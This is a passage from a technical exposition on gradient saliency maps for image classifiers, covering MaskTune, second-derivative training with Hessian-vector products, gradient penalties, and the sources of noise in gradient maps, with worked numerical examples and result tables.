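2. For every training image, compute a map for the predicted class using a variant of Grad-CAM.
3. Set to zero the pixels where the map exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations. This can never be more than a fifth of the map and is usually much less.
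4. Continue training on the masked images for one epoch at a low learning rate.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that higher learning rates or more epochs made the network forget the features it had learned first. Lower thresholds removed too much of the image, and higher ones removed too little. The team computed the masks once, after ordinary training, so the network couldn't change them during fine-tuning.

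The clearest test used MNIST digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In the training set, a small blue square appeared in the corner of 99% of the images in the first class and 1% of those in the second. The biased test set reversed this, with a square on every digit from 5 to 9 and none on the others. A network that relied only on the square would misclassify almost every image in that test set.

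MaskTune scored 98.26% on this test, and masking random windows scored 59.06%. On ordinary digits without squares, the scores were 98.46% and 91.02%. The difference shows that the map found the square far more reliably than chance, although a compact square in a fixed place is easy to find.

With two coloured patches instead of one, a single round of MaskTune reached only 24.68% on the biased test, presumably because the network switched from one patch to the other. A second round that kept the first mask and added a new one raised the score to 97.01%. Replacing the first mask gave 30.69%, since the first patch became visible again. The number of rounds therefore matters a great deal, but users may not know how many shortcuts their data contain. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training images.

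The results on photographs were more modest. The table compares ordinary training with MaskTune on two datasets. In CelebA, the network has to recognise hair colour and may use gender as a shortcut. In Waterbirds, it has to recognise a type of bird and may use the background. The worst group is the combination of class and shortcut on which the network is least accurate, such as blond men, who make up 0.85% of CelebA's training images.

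| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | MaskTune, worst group | Ordinary training, average | MaskTune, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.2% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 80.8% | 86.4% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

MaskTune improved accuracy on the worst group without group labels, but average accuracy fell on both datasets. This is expected when a shortcut predicts the answer for most images. On Waterbirds, a method trained with group labels did better than MaskTune, with 89.3% accuracy on the worst group and 94.4% on average.

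On the full ImageNet dataset, which had no planted shortcut, accuracy fell from 78.86% to 78.21%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point to large gains for some classes, such as "projectile, missile", which rose from 25% to 80%, and "crane", from 44% to 82%. Since the average fell, other classes must have lost more in total than these gained. ImageNet also has a separate class called "missile", so part of the first gain may have come from the network switching its predictions from one nearly identical label to the other.

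They prove that if training always finds the simplest model that fits the data, the model after masking is at least as complex as the one before. This follows directly from the assumption, and it doesn't show whether the new evidence is better, because a more complex model could rely on another shortcut.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also multiplied the two networks' probabilities and withheld a prediction when the product was low. This reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.96% when classifying every image to 4.74% when classifying about 90% of them. An earlier method, one-sided prediction, had a similar error of 4.67% when classifying the same share of images.

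Crum, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *SAGE*, raise a broader objection to training with saliency. They say existing approaches often depend on a model's internal mechanisms, which may be unreliable, and they trace many of the difficulties to applying the guidance only in image space. Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues give the example of a medical device or camera that slightly changes the colour of every pixel. A network could use that change to identify where an image came from, and masking the image's most salient region would leave the clue in all the other pixels.

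## When second derivatives are needed and what they cost

A gradient mask needs only first derivatives if the program treats the finished mask as a fixed array. MaskTune, saliency guided training and the cropping methods for multimodal models all use masks this way. Optimising a mask for a fixed network also needs only first derivatives, because the search adjusts the mask values directly.

Training needs second derivatives when it differentiates a quantity that already contains a gradient. GAIN does this by adjusting the weights through the mask, and other methods do it by adding a penalty on the gradient to the loss. Both require mixed derivatives, which measure how a pixel's gradient changes with a network weight. A few saliency methods use second derivatives without training. They use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of inputs, which describes how the effect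 of one pixel depends on the value of another.

### Training through a mask

Let g_i be the derivative of the class score s with respect to pixel i, and let m_i = T(g_i) be the mask value, where T is the thresholding rule. The masked image is x′_i = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) r_i, and training minimises a loss L computed from the network's output for x′. A weight θ affects this loss both by changing how the network responds to x′ and by changing the gradients that determine the mask. The chain rule gives

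dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + Σ_i (∂L/∂x′_i) (x_i − r_i) T′(g_i) ∂²s/∂θ∂x_i

The first term treats the masked image as fixed, and the sum adds the weight's effect through the mask. Read from right to left, the factors in the sum describe how the weight changes a pixel's gradient, how the gradient changes the mask value, how the mask value moves the pixel towards or away from its fill, and how that movement changes the loss.

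For a sign mask, T jumps from 0 to 1 at a gradient of zero and is flat everywhere else. Its slope T′ is therefore zero for almost every pixel, so the sum is zero and provides no training signal about which pixels to select. Keeping the top half of pixels by absolute value and using the quantile transform both have the same problem, because ranks change only in jumps.

A sigmoid mask m has the slope m(1 − m), which is never zero. For example, a classifier with one pixel has the score s = θx, where x = 1 and the fill is black. Its gradient is θ, so the masked pixel has the value σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid, and the masked image scores θσ(θ). If the loss is this score, its derivative with respect to θ is σ(θ) + θσ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), where the second term comes from differentiating the mask. At θ = 1, the terms are 0.73 and 0.20, for a total of 0.93. At θ = −2, they are 0.12 and −0.21, for a total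 of −0.09, so the mask term reverses the direction of the update.

Making the sigmoid steeper brings it closer to a sign mask but concentrates almost all of the training signal on pixels whose gradients are close to zero. For example, if the program divides the gradient by 0.1 before applying the sigmoid, the slope is 2.5 for a pixel with zero gradient and only about 0.0005 for a pixel with a gradient of 1.

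Stop-gradient takes less computation than second derivatives. The program computes the mask, treats it as a constant, and keeps only the first term. This doesn't change the gradient for a hard mask, such as the one in saliency guided training, because the dropped term is already zero.

With a soft mask, stop-gradient prevents training from directly adjusting which pixels the mask selects, and it can move the weights in a direction that increases the loss. In the one-pixel example at θ = −2, a gradient descent step using only the first term would lower θ. But once the program recomputes the mask, lowering θ to −2.1 raises the loss from −0.238 to −0.229, while raising θ to −1.9 lowers the loss to −0.247.

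### Double backpropagation and Hessian-vector products

The sum over mixed derivatives looks unaffordable. AlexNet has about 60 million weights and 150,528 inputs, so it has about 9 trillion mixed derivatives. Fortunately, training needs only a weighted sum of them for each weight. If v_i stands for the first three factors in the sum, held constant, the whole sum equals

∂/∂θ (v · ∇_x s)

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to all the weights at once. The first backward pass computes the pixel gradient, and the second goes backward through that calculation. This method, called double backpropagation, needs extra memory because the second pass uses intermediate values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

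The same trick works when both derivatives are with respect to pixels. Differentiating v · ∇_x s with respect to the image gives Hv, the Hessian times the vector v, without computing the Hessian itself. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed that computing this product exactly takes about as much work as a gradient. His method differentiates every line of the gradient calculation in the direction v.

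The earlier two-input function, y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), shows how. Its gradient has two entries:

g₁ = 1/x₁ + x₂ and g₂ = x₁ − cos(x₂)

Differentiating them in the direction v gives the two entries of Hv:

−v₁/x₁² + v₂ and v₁ + v₂ sin(x₂)

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the direction v = (0, 1) gives 1 and −0.959, so a slight increase in x₂ raises the derivative with respect to x₁ and lowers the derivative with respect to x₂. The procedure turns each multiplication in the gradient calculation into two multiplications and an addition, so the total computation grows only by a small factor.

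One can also approximate the product by subtracting two gradients. Moving x₂ from 5 to 5.1 changes the gradient from (5.5, 1.716) to (5.6, 1.622), and dividing the difference by 0.1 gives 1 and −0.943. A smaller step improves the approximation at first, but the two gradients eventually become so similar that rounding errors dominate the difference. Pearlmutter developed the exact method partly to avoid this problem.

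In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about twice as much computation as a gradient, or four times as much as evaluating the function. A benchmark on the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, tested this on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with a ResNet-34, a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With compiled code in the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, another library, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT, possibly because some of the functions needed were new and could not use PyTorch's compiler. Products generally needed two to three times as much memory as gradients. These derivatives were with respect to weights, but derivatives with respect to pixels use much the same passes.

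The full Hessian for 150,528 inputs has 150,528² entries, or about 22.7 billion, which take up 91 GB at four bytes each. Because it is symmetric, only half needs to be stored, but that is still 45 GB for one class score and one image. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column, so computing all of it this way would take 150,528 products, or 75 minutes at 30 milliseconds each.

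### Zero curvature in ReLU networks

In a network built from ReLUs and linear layers, the Hessian of a class score with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change which ones do which. Near a given image, the score is therefore a linear function of the pixels, so its second derivatives are zero. The exceptions are images where some ReLU's input is exactly zero, because the ReLU's derivative isn't defined there.

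Pixels can interact even when the Hessian is zero. For example, the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both pixels are 1. Turning either pixel black lowers the score to 0, and turning the other one black has no further effect. The Hessian is zero at the original image because this interaction appears only after the change has switched the ReLU off.

The mixed derivatives are usually not zero. In the small network s = u·ReLU(wx), with x = 1, w = 2 and u = 3, the pixel gradient is uw = 6. A small change in x doesn't affect this gradient, but it changes at a rate of 2 with u and 3 with w. Training can therefore reduce a pixel's gradient even when the score has no curvature in that pixel. The derivative gives no information about weight changes that would switch a ReLU on or off, because it treats each switch as fixed.

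With a smooth activation function a in place of the ReLU, the pixel gradient is u w a′(wx), and its derivative with respect to w is

u a′(wx) + u w x a″(wx)

The second term is zero for a ReLU. For a smooth function, it describes how the unit's responsiveness changes with the weight.

Probabilities and losses are curved even in a ReLU network, because the softmax function is curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived the input Hessian of the usual classification loss for such a network:

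H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

Each column of W is the gradient of one class score, p lists the class probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a single pixel, the formula reduces to the variance of the pixel's score gradients across classes, weighted by probability. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and score gradients of 1, 3 and 0, the loss has a second derivative of about 0.91, even though each score has a second derivative of zero.

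To get curvature from the scores themselves, one can replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function that resembles it:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, make this replacement without retraining the network. They cite a proof that it barely changes the outputs and gradients. But the local curvature depends heavily on β. At z = 0.5, the second derivative is 0.39 for β = 2, 0.07 for β = 10 and practically zero for β = 100. A larger β concentrates the same total change in slope in a narrower range around z = 0, so a Hessian taken at a single image partly reflects the choice of β. Averaging along a path that crosses this range reduces the dependence.

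### Penalising the gradient in chosen places

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used double backpropagation to stop networks from relying on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

where n runs over the training examples, d over the input values, k over the classes and i over the weights. The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last discourages large weights. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 for an input marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. The marked pixels stay visible, unlike those that MaskTune removes, but the network pays a penalty for responding to them. Updating the weights requires the derivative of a squared gradient, which is where the mixed derivatives enter.

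Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a version of MNIST with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network with two small hidden layers scored 99.6% on the training images and only 55% on the test images. Penalising the gradient inside the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. The penalty covers only tiny changes in brightness, but the test squares could differ from the expected shade by up to 225 levels. Suppressing the response to tiny changes evidently suppressed the response to large ones too in this case, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

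Another test combined measurements of iris flowers with measurements from a breast cancer dataset, so that either set could predict the class. Accuracy averaged 92%, but removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered it to 81%. With a penalty on the iris measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose using ordinary validation data, because that data may contain the same misleading clue as the training data, and a network that relies on the clue would then score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are similar in size, and they used 1,000 in most experiments. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

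Summing the log probabilities over the classes also makes the penalty depend on the model's confidence. With two classes, the derivative inside the penalty equals (1 − 2p) times the difference between the two score gradients, where p is the probability of the first class. The penalty is therefore strongest for confident predictions and vanishes when p = 0.5, where a small change could switch the prediction. Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log probability of the predicted class.

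They also tried building A without human annotations. After training a network, they marked the inputs whose gradients were at least 67% as large as the largest one, then trained a new network with a penalty on its gradients at those inputs. Training requires double backpropagation because the penalty is on gradients, even though the magnitude mask is treated as a constant. On the altered MNIST, one round was enough to restore normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks were using the squares again.

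Ross and colleagues note that it can be hard to mark irrelevant pixels when single pixels have no clear meaning. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach that avoids this by penalising the squared influence of a chosen internal feature on the output. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird during training, accuracy on the worst group still reached its ceiling.

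In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) report that a gradient penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. They also warn that software may not support second derivatives for every operation.

### Replacing the second backward pass

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid double backpropagation by measuring the gradient's length with a small step. They penalise large gradients of the loss ℓ over the whole image, to make the network harder to fool with slight alterations. One backward pass gives the direction d, which is the gradient divided by its own length. They treat d as a constant and use the approximation

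‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)², with h = 0.01

A second ordinary backward pass through the right-hand side then gives the weight update.

Treating d as constant introduces almost no error here, unlike treating a soft mask as constant. The gradient's length is d · ∇ℓ, which a weight can change through ∇ℓ or d. But d always has length one, so it can only turn, and a slight turn away from the gradient's direction doesn't change the product to first order. The only error comes from the step size. By the same argument, the shortcut should work for the penalty of Ross and colleagues if d contains only the gradient entries that A marks.

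Finlay and Oberman found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with the penalty took about 33 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 20 hours without it. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. The correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions for 7.7% to 10.3% of images, depending on the penalty's strength, compared with 6.9% without the penalty.

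### Attention kernels and the second backward pass

Transformers usually compute attention with FlashAttention, a kernel (a specialised program for graphics processors) that saves memory by never storing the full table of attention weights between tokens. A first backward pass works normally, so a mask used as a constant causes no difficulty. But *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, FlashAttention did not support a second backward pass.

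In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, a user trying to compute a Hessian for a GPT model got an error message that the derivative of FlashAttention's backward pass "is not implemented". Another user solved the problem by writing attention out as separate matrix multiplications and a softmax, which PyTorch can differentiate twice.

That solution stores the tables that FlashAttention avoids storing. Givans and colleagues tested one attention layer with 12 heads on a batch of four sequences. At 8,192 tokens, one set of attention weights has 3.2 billion entries and takes 6.4 GB at two bytes each. The second backward pass needs several tables of this size, and PyTorch's ordinary method ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor. Their kernel, FlashBoB, computes the exact result in small blocks and handled 262,144 tokens on the same processor. On complete language models, it was 1.6 to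 3.8 times as fast as the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory.

Ordinary image classifiers rarely need such a kernel. A vision transformer that divides a 224 × 224 image into 16 × 16 patches has 196 patch tokens, so each table has fewer than 40,000 entries. *GradMem* (2026), which compares several ways to differentiate attention twice, found the plain method the most practical for short sequences. At 1,024 tokens, a custom version reduced backward computation time from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB. Models that process large photographs as thousands of tokens would benefit more.

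Another solution is forward-mode differentiation, which avoids differentiating the backward kernel. It computes the rate of change of every value along with the value itself, so one forward pass gives v · ∇_x s for a chosen direction v. A single backward pass through that calculation then gives the weight update. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses a forward-mode attention kernel this way to compute an exact gradient penalty.

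### What the Hessian adds to a saliency map

The Hessian promises a better prediction of what a change to the image will do:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ, with Δ = x′ − x

Adding the Hessian term improves the gradient's prediction for small changes. In the two-input function, raising x₂ from 5 to 5.1 increases the result by 0.1669. The gradient alone predicts 0.1716, and adding the Hessian term gives 0.1668. But when x₂ drops from 5 to zero, the result decreases by 10.96. The gradient alone predicts a decrease of 8.58, and adding the Hessian term gives a much less accurate 20.57. Second derivatives describe the curvature at the original image, and masking moves pixels far from their original values.

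Singla and colleagues used the Hessian to define importance in terms of the small change that would most increase the loss. They choose Δ to maximise

∇ℓ · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ₁‖Δ‖₁ − λ₂‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of their squares. The size of the change at each pixel is its saliency. If λ₁ is zero and H is left out, the best Δ is proportional to the gradient, and the method gives the ordinary absolute gradient map of the loss.

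Their formula for the Hessian makes the calculation feasible. With 1,000 classes, the matrix W has 150,528 × 1,000 entries and takes up 0.6 GB, while the full Hessian would take up 91 GB. Finding the main directions of curvature for a ResNet-50 took about 4.2 seconds per image.

The Hessian provably changes the map very little when there are many classes, the network is confident, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. Nearly all the curvature then lies along one direction, which is almost parallel to the gradient. The Hessian term therefore makes the best Δ longer without turning it, and rescaling the map for display removes the difference. With only two classes, the curvature and gradient directions match exactly at any level of confidence, because both depend only on the difference between the two score gradients.

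On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, maps with and without the Hessian were nearly the same for confident predictions and differed substantially for uncertain ones, which is consistent with the theory. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the Hessian makes the map more faithful in uncertain cases, but they compared the maps only by eye. The improvement they emphasise, less scattered noise, came from the λ₁ penalty, which sets small values to zero and works equally well without second derivatives.

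Second derivatives have a clearer use in showing which inputs work together. Janizek and colleagues do this with Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. For two different inputs i and j, an image x and a baseline b, the interaction is

Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

Each input also has its own value, Γ_ii, equal to its Integrated Gradients value minus its interactions with all the other inputs. The individual and pairwise values add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method extends the completeness property to pairs.

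Janizek and colleagues show the benefit of second derivatives with a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. The function f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ behaves the same way. With both inputs on and a baseline of zero, the output is 0 and Integrated Gradients gives each input 0, just as it would if both were off. Integrated Hessians assigns 0.5 to each input on its own and −0.5 to each of the two interaction entries, which shows that the inputs cancel each other out. The ordinary Hessian can miss this in a trained network because the output may be flat around every real example and curve between them.

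The separate values still need careful reading. For f = x₁x₂, neither input has any effect unless the other is nonzero. Yet at x = (1, 1), Integrated Hessians assigns 0.25 to each input alone and 0.25 to each of the two interaction entries, so half of a pure interaction appears as separate contributions.

Janizek and colleagues compared Integrated Hessians with other methods on simulated data with ten inputs and known interactions. It found the largest interactions faster than every alternative except, in one plotted case, a much slower approximation based on Shapley values. They also timed the methods on small networks with 5, 50 and 500 inputs. Integrated Hessians was slower than the existing methods when there were few inputs, but it scaled better. For 500 inputs and 1,000 examples, they estimated that the Shapley approximation would have taken 1,000 hours.

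Even 500 inputs are far fewer than the 150,528 in a photograph, where the table of interactions would again have 22.7 billion entries. Grouping the pixels into 196 square regions reduces the table to 38,416 entries. A single Hessian-vector product at each point on the path can then give the interactions between one region and all the others, if v equals the difference between image and baseline inside that region and zero elsewhere. The full table therefore needs 196 products per point instead of 150,528.

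## Noise, saturation and instability in gradients

Removing a pixel is often too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect reliably, as the earlier examples showed. The gradient can be unreliable even for small changes, because two images that look identical to a person can have very different gradients.

### Saturation

The function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) of two pixels has zero gradient for both at (1, 1), because their sum is 2 and a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. Yet turning both pixels black lowers the output from 1 to 0. A mask that keeps positive gradients discards both pixels, and a magnitude mask ranks them below any pixel with a nonzero gradient. Removing one pixel at a time doesn't reveal their importance either, because the other keeps the output at 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, in general, a feature can matter a great deal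 and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients does find both pixels. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 until the inputs reach 0.5 and 0 after that. Each pixel therefore receives the average, 0.5, and the two values add up to the output of 1. These values don't show that either pixel alone would produce the same output.

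With a grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the path starts at the cap and every gradient along it is zero, so both pixels receive zero attribution. This is correct if masked pixels are filled with grey, since turning both grey leaves the output at 1, but wrong if they are filled with black. In a deep network, the user usually can't tell in advance whether a baseline lies on a flat part of the function.

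Averaging along a path also takes time. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for 100 images on a ResNet-50, the plain gradient took 0.78 seconds and Integrated Gradients took 42.7 seconds.

SmoothGrad takes about as long but hardly helps with saturation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum x₁ + x₂ falls below 1 in only about one noisy copy in 5,000, so the average gradient over 50 copies will almost always be exactly zero. With more noise, more copies would fall on the slope, but the average would then describe images further from the original.

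Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, point out that the gradient of a class probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This can happen even where the class scores don't saturate. With two classes, the gradient equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the score gradients. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. It is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the signs or rankings of the gradients, but when it is small, a sigmoid mask with a fixed scale would produce a nearly even blend of image and fill.

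### Competing explanations of the noise

Saturation can make an important pixel faint, but it doesn't explain why gradient maps also have bright specks all over the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) compares several explanations. One is that the network really does depend on those scattered pixels. Another is that the specks come from meaningless jumps in the gradient of a piecewise-linear network, which happen whenever a ReLU switches on or off. Kim and colleagues proposed a third, that irrelevant features pass through the network. A ReLU lets through any positive input, whether or not the class depends on it, and the gradient then flows back along the same route to the background.

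Kim and colleagues tested whether the noise in gradient maps marks pixels that matter to the network's prediction. They covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as usual. Its gradient maps were not zero on the patch, even though the patch contained no information about the class, so they concluded that the maps can mark pixels that don't matter to the prediction.

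That conclusion is too strong. The patch is irrelevant to the task, but the network may still respond to it, in which case the gradient correctly reflects that response. The measured version of the test used the same patch in every image. A constant patch can't cause any errors, so it created no training pressure to remove the network's sensitivity to it. The result fits their own explanation well, and under that explanation the gradient accurately describes a network that hasn't filtered its input.

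In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images, by hand or by similar means, then switched off object or background features in the network's intermediate layers in random order. Switching off object features reduced the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score much more than switching off background features did. Yet the feature maps seemed to retain background features about as often as object features. Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left the measurement to future work, so this step, which is central to their explanation, has the weakest support.

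Their remedy, RectGrad, filters the gradient on its way back. Let a be a unit's activation and R the gradient that reaches it. The gradient continues only if

a × R > τ

where the threshold τ is a high percentile of these products in each layer, usually the 98th in their comparisons. Four units with activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000 have products of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, RectGrad picks the second. The first has the largest activation and the fourth has the largest gradient, but neither contributes as much to the output.

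Filtering at every layer works better than thresholding the finished map, because a small irrelevant gradient in a late layer can grow as the backward pass multiplies it by the weights of each earlier layer. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, percentile thresholds between 80 and 90 left the butterfly and some flowers or grass, while thresholds above 95 left mostly the spots on its wings.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels in CIFAR-10 images and retrained networks on the modified images. Lower scores are better in both tests.

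| Ranking | Highest-ranked pixels replaced | Lowest-ranked pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient × input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The plain gradient did no better than a random order. RectGrad's advantage over gradient × input is tiny in the first test and large in the second, which suggests that RectGrad is mainly good at finding pixels to discard. However, its output is not the network's gradient, so the first-order formula for the effect of a mask doesn't apply to it.

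*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects features the model has learned or only the limits of the method.

### Shattered gradients

Some mathematics supports the explanation based on kinks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the derivative of networks with random weights and a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The derivative changed gradually from one input to the next with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

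The cause is that the gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path counts only if every ReLU along it is on. For a typical input, half of the ReLUs in a layer are on. For two typical inputs, a quarter are on for both, so the second input shares only half of the first one's active units in each layer. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

1 / 2^L

which is about 0.001 after ten layers. ResNets have skip connections that carry a signal past each block of layers, and these preserve much more of the structure. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled down to a tenth. If the gradients were normally distributed, their signs would agree 53% of the time in the first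 case and 75% in the second.

These results concern untrained networks and pairs of quite different inputs. A photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it share far more active units than such pairs do, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theory therefore explains how depth can produce noisy gradients, but not how noisy a trained classifier's gradients are.

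Woerl and colleagues measured a related kind of noise by training 30 ResNet-18s on Imagenette, changing only the random choices made in training. All 30 reached 87% to 89% accuracy. The average of their gradients was about 0.59 times the spread around it, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. For a pixel whose average gradient is 0.59 standard deviations from zero, about 28% of the networks would give the opposite sign, again assuming a normal distribution. Wider networks were less noisy, and deeper ones were noisier.

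This doesn't make a mask wrong about the network it came from, but it matters to someone who trains a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict a disease. For that purpose, Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of tens of separately trained networks, which multiplies the computation needed for training by the same number.

### Checkerboards from pooling

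Muzellec and colleagues traced much of the noise to max-pooling, which many image networks use to shrink their feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The backward pass sends the block's whole gradient to the position of the largest value and nothing to the others. In a 2 × 2 block, a gradient of 1 becomes 1, 0, 0 and 0, while average-pooling would give each position 0.25. Repeating this over the whole map produces a checkerboard pattern, and a slight change to the image can move the gradient to a different position.

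In a ResNet-50, the share of the gradient made up of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change within a few pixels, jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained network had the same jumps, so training wasn't the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made them much smaller. Removing the high frequencies barely changed how well the gradient predicted the effect of a small change to the image, which suggests that they carry little information.

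Their filter, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cutoff from the gradient's Fourier transform, then transforms the result back. For each network and method, they chose the cutoff that maximised the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 images. The table gives this difference on another 1,280 images. RISE, included for comparison, covers random regions and uses no gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, filtered | ViT | ViT, filtered | Seconds per 100 images, ResNet-50, unfiltered |
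|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 46.6 |
| RISE | 0.41 | n/a | 0.18 | n/a | 626 |

On the ResNet-50, filtering the plain gradient improved the score more than replacing it with SmoothGrad, and it added only about a tenth of a second. The filter was tuned for what the test rewards, but random smooth maps scored below random speckled ones, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain. The filter doesn't always help. For Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt, it lowered the score from 0.11 to 0.07.

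The filter also removes fine detail. In one example, the best cutoff was 10 cycles across the image, so the finest remaining pattern repeats about every 22 pixels. A sign mask made from such a map selects regions where brightening tends to raise the score, but can't distinguish adjacent pixels.

### Why a threshold at zero is fragile

Noise from any source affects a sign mask mostly by changing the signs of the smallest gradients. For each of the eight gradients used earlier to compare thresholds, the table gives the chance that adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes its sign.

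| Gradient | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing sign | about 0 | 0.8% | 3.6% | 27% | 42% | 34% | 0.1% | about 0 |

On average, about one pixel in eight crosses the threshold, nearly always one of the three with the smallest absolute gradients. Those three hold less than 5% of the total absolute gradient, so the map hardly changes even though the mask changes noticeably. The mask replaces those pixels as completely as any others.

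Noise can also move pixels into or out of a magnitude mask when their gradients are near its cutoff. With the same noise, the gradients of 1.2 and 0.9 would swap order about a third of the time. But most gradients in a photograph are tiny, so few pixels are near a high cutoff. Raising the sign mask's threshold somewhat above zero also helps, because it leaves fewer pixels near the threshold.

Discarding the sign before averaging is a more drastic solution. Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the gradients, because gradients taken at different noise levels can otherwise cancel out. Muzellec and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the ResNet-50, averaging squared gradients scored 0.36 without any filter, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad. The squared version also appeared about seventy times more stable, but that comparison is doubtful because the stability score is a distance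 between two maps, and squaring numbers below one shrinks both maps and hence the distance.

The main method in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps a sign in the result by replacing the gradient's sign at each step along the path with the direction in which the output moved over that step. The two path methods that work this way were the most faithful and stable in the paper's comparison. Putting the gradient's sign back into an otherwise identical method made the results worse.

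### Image changes too small to see

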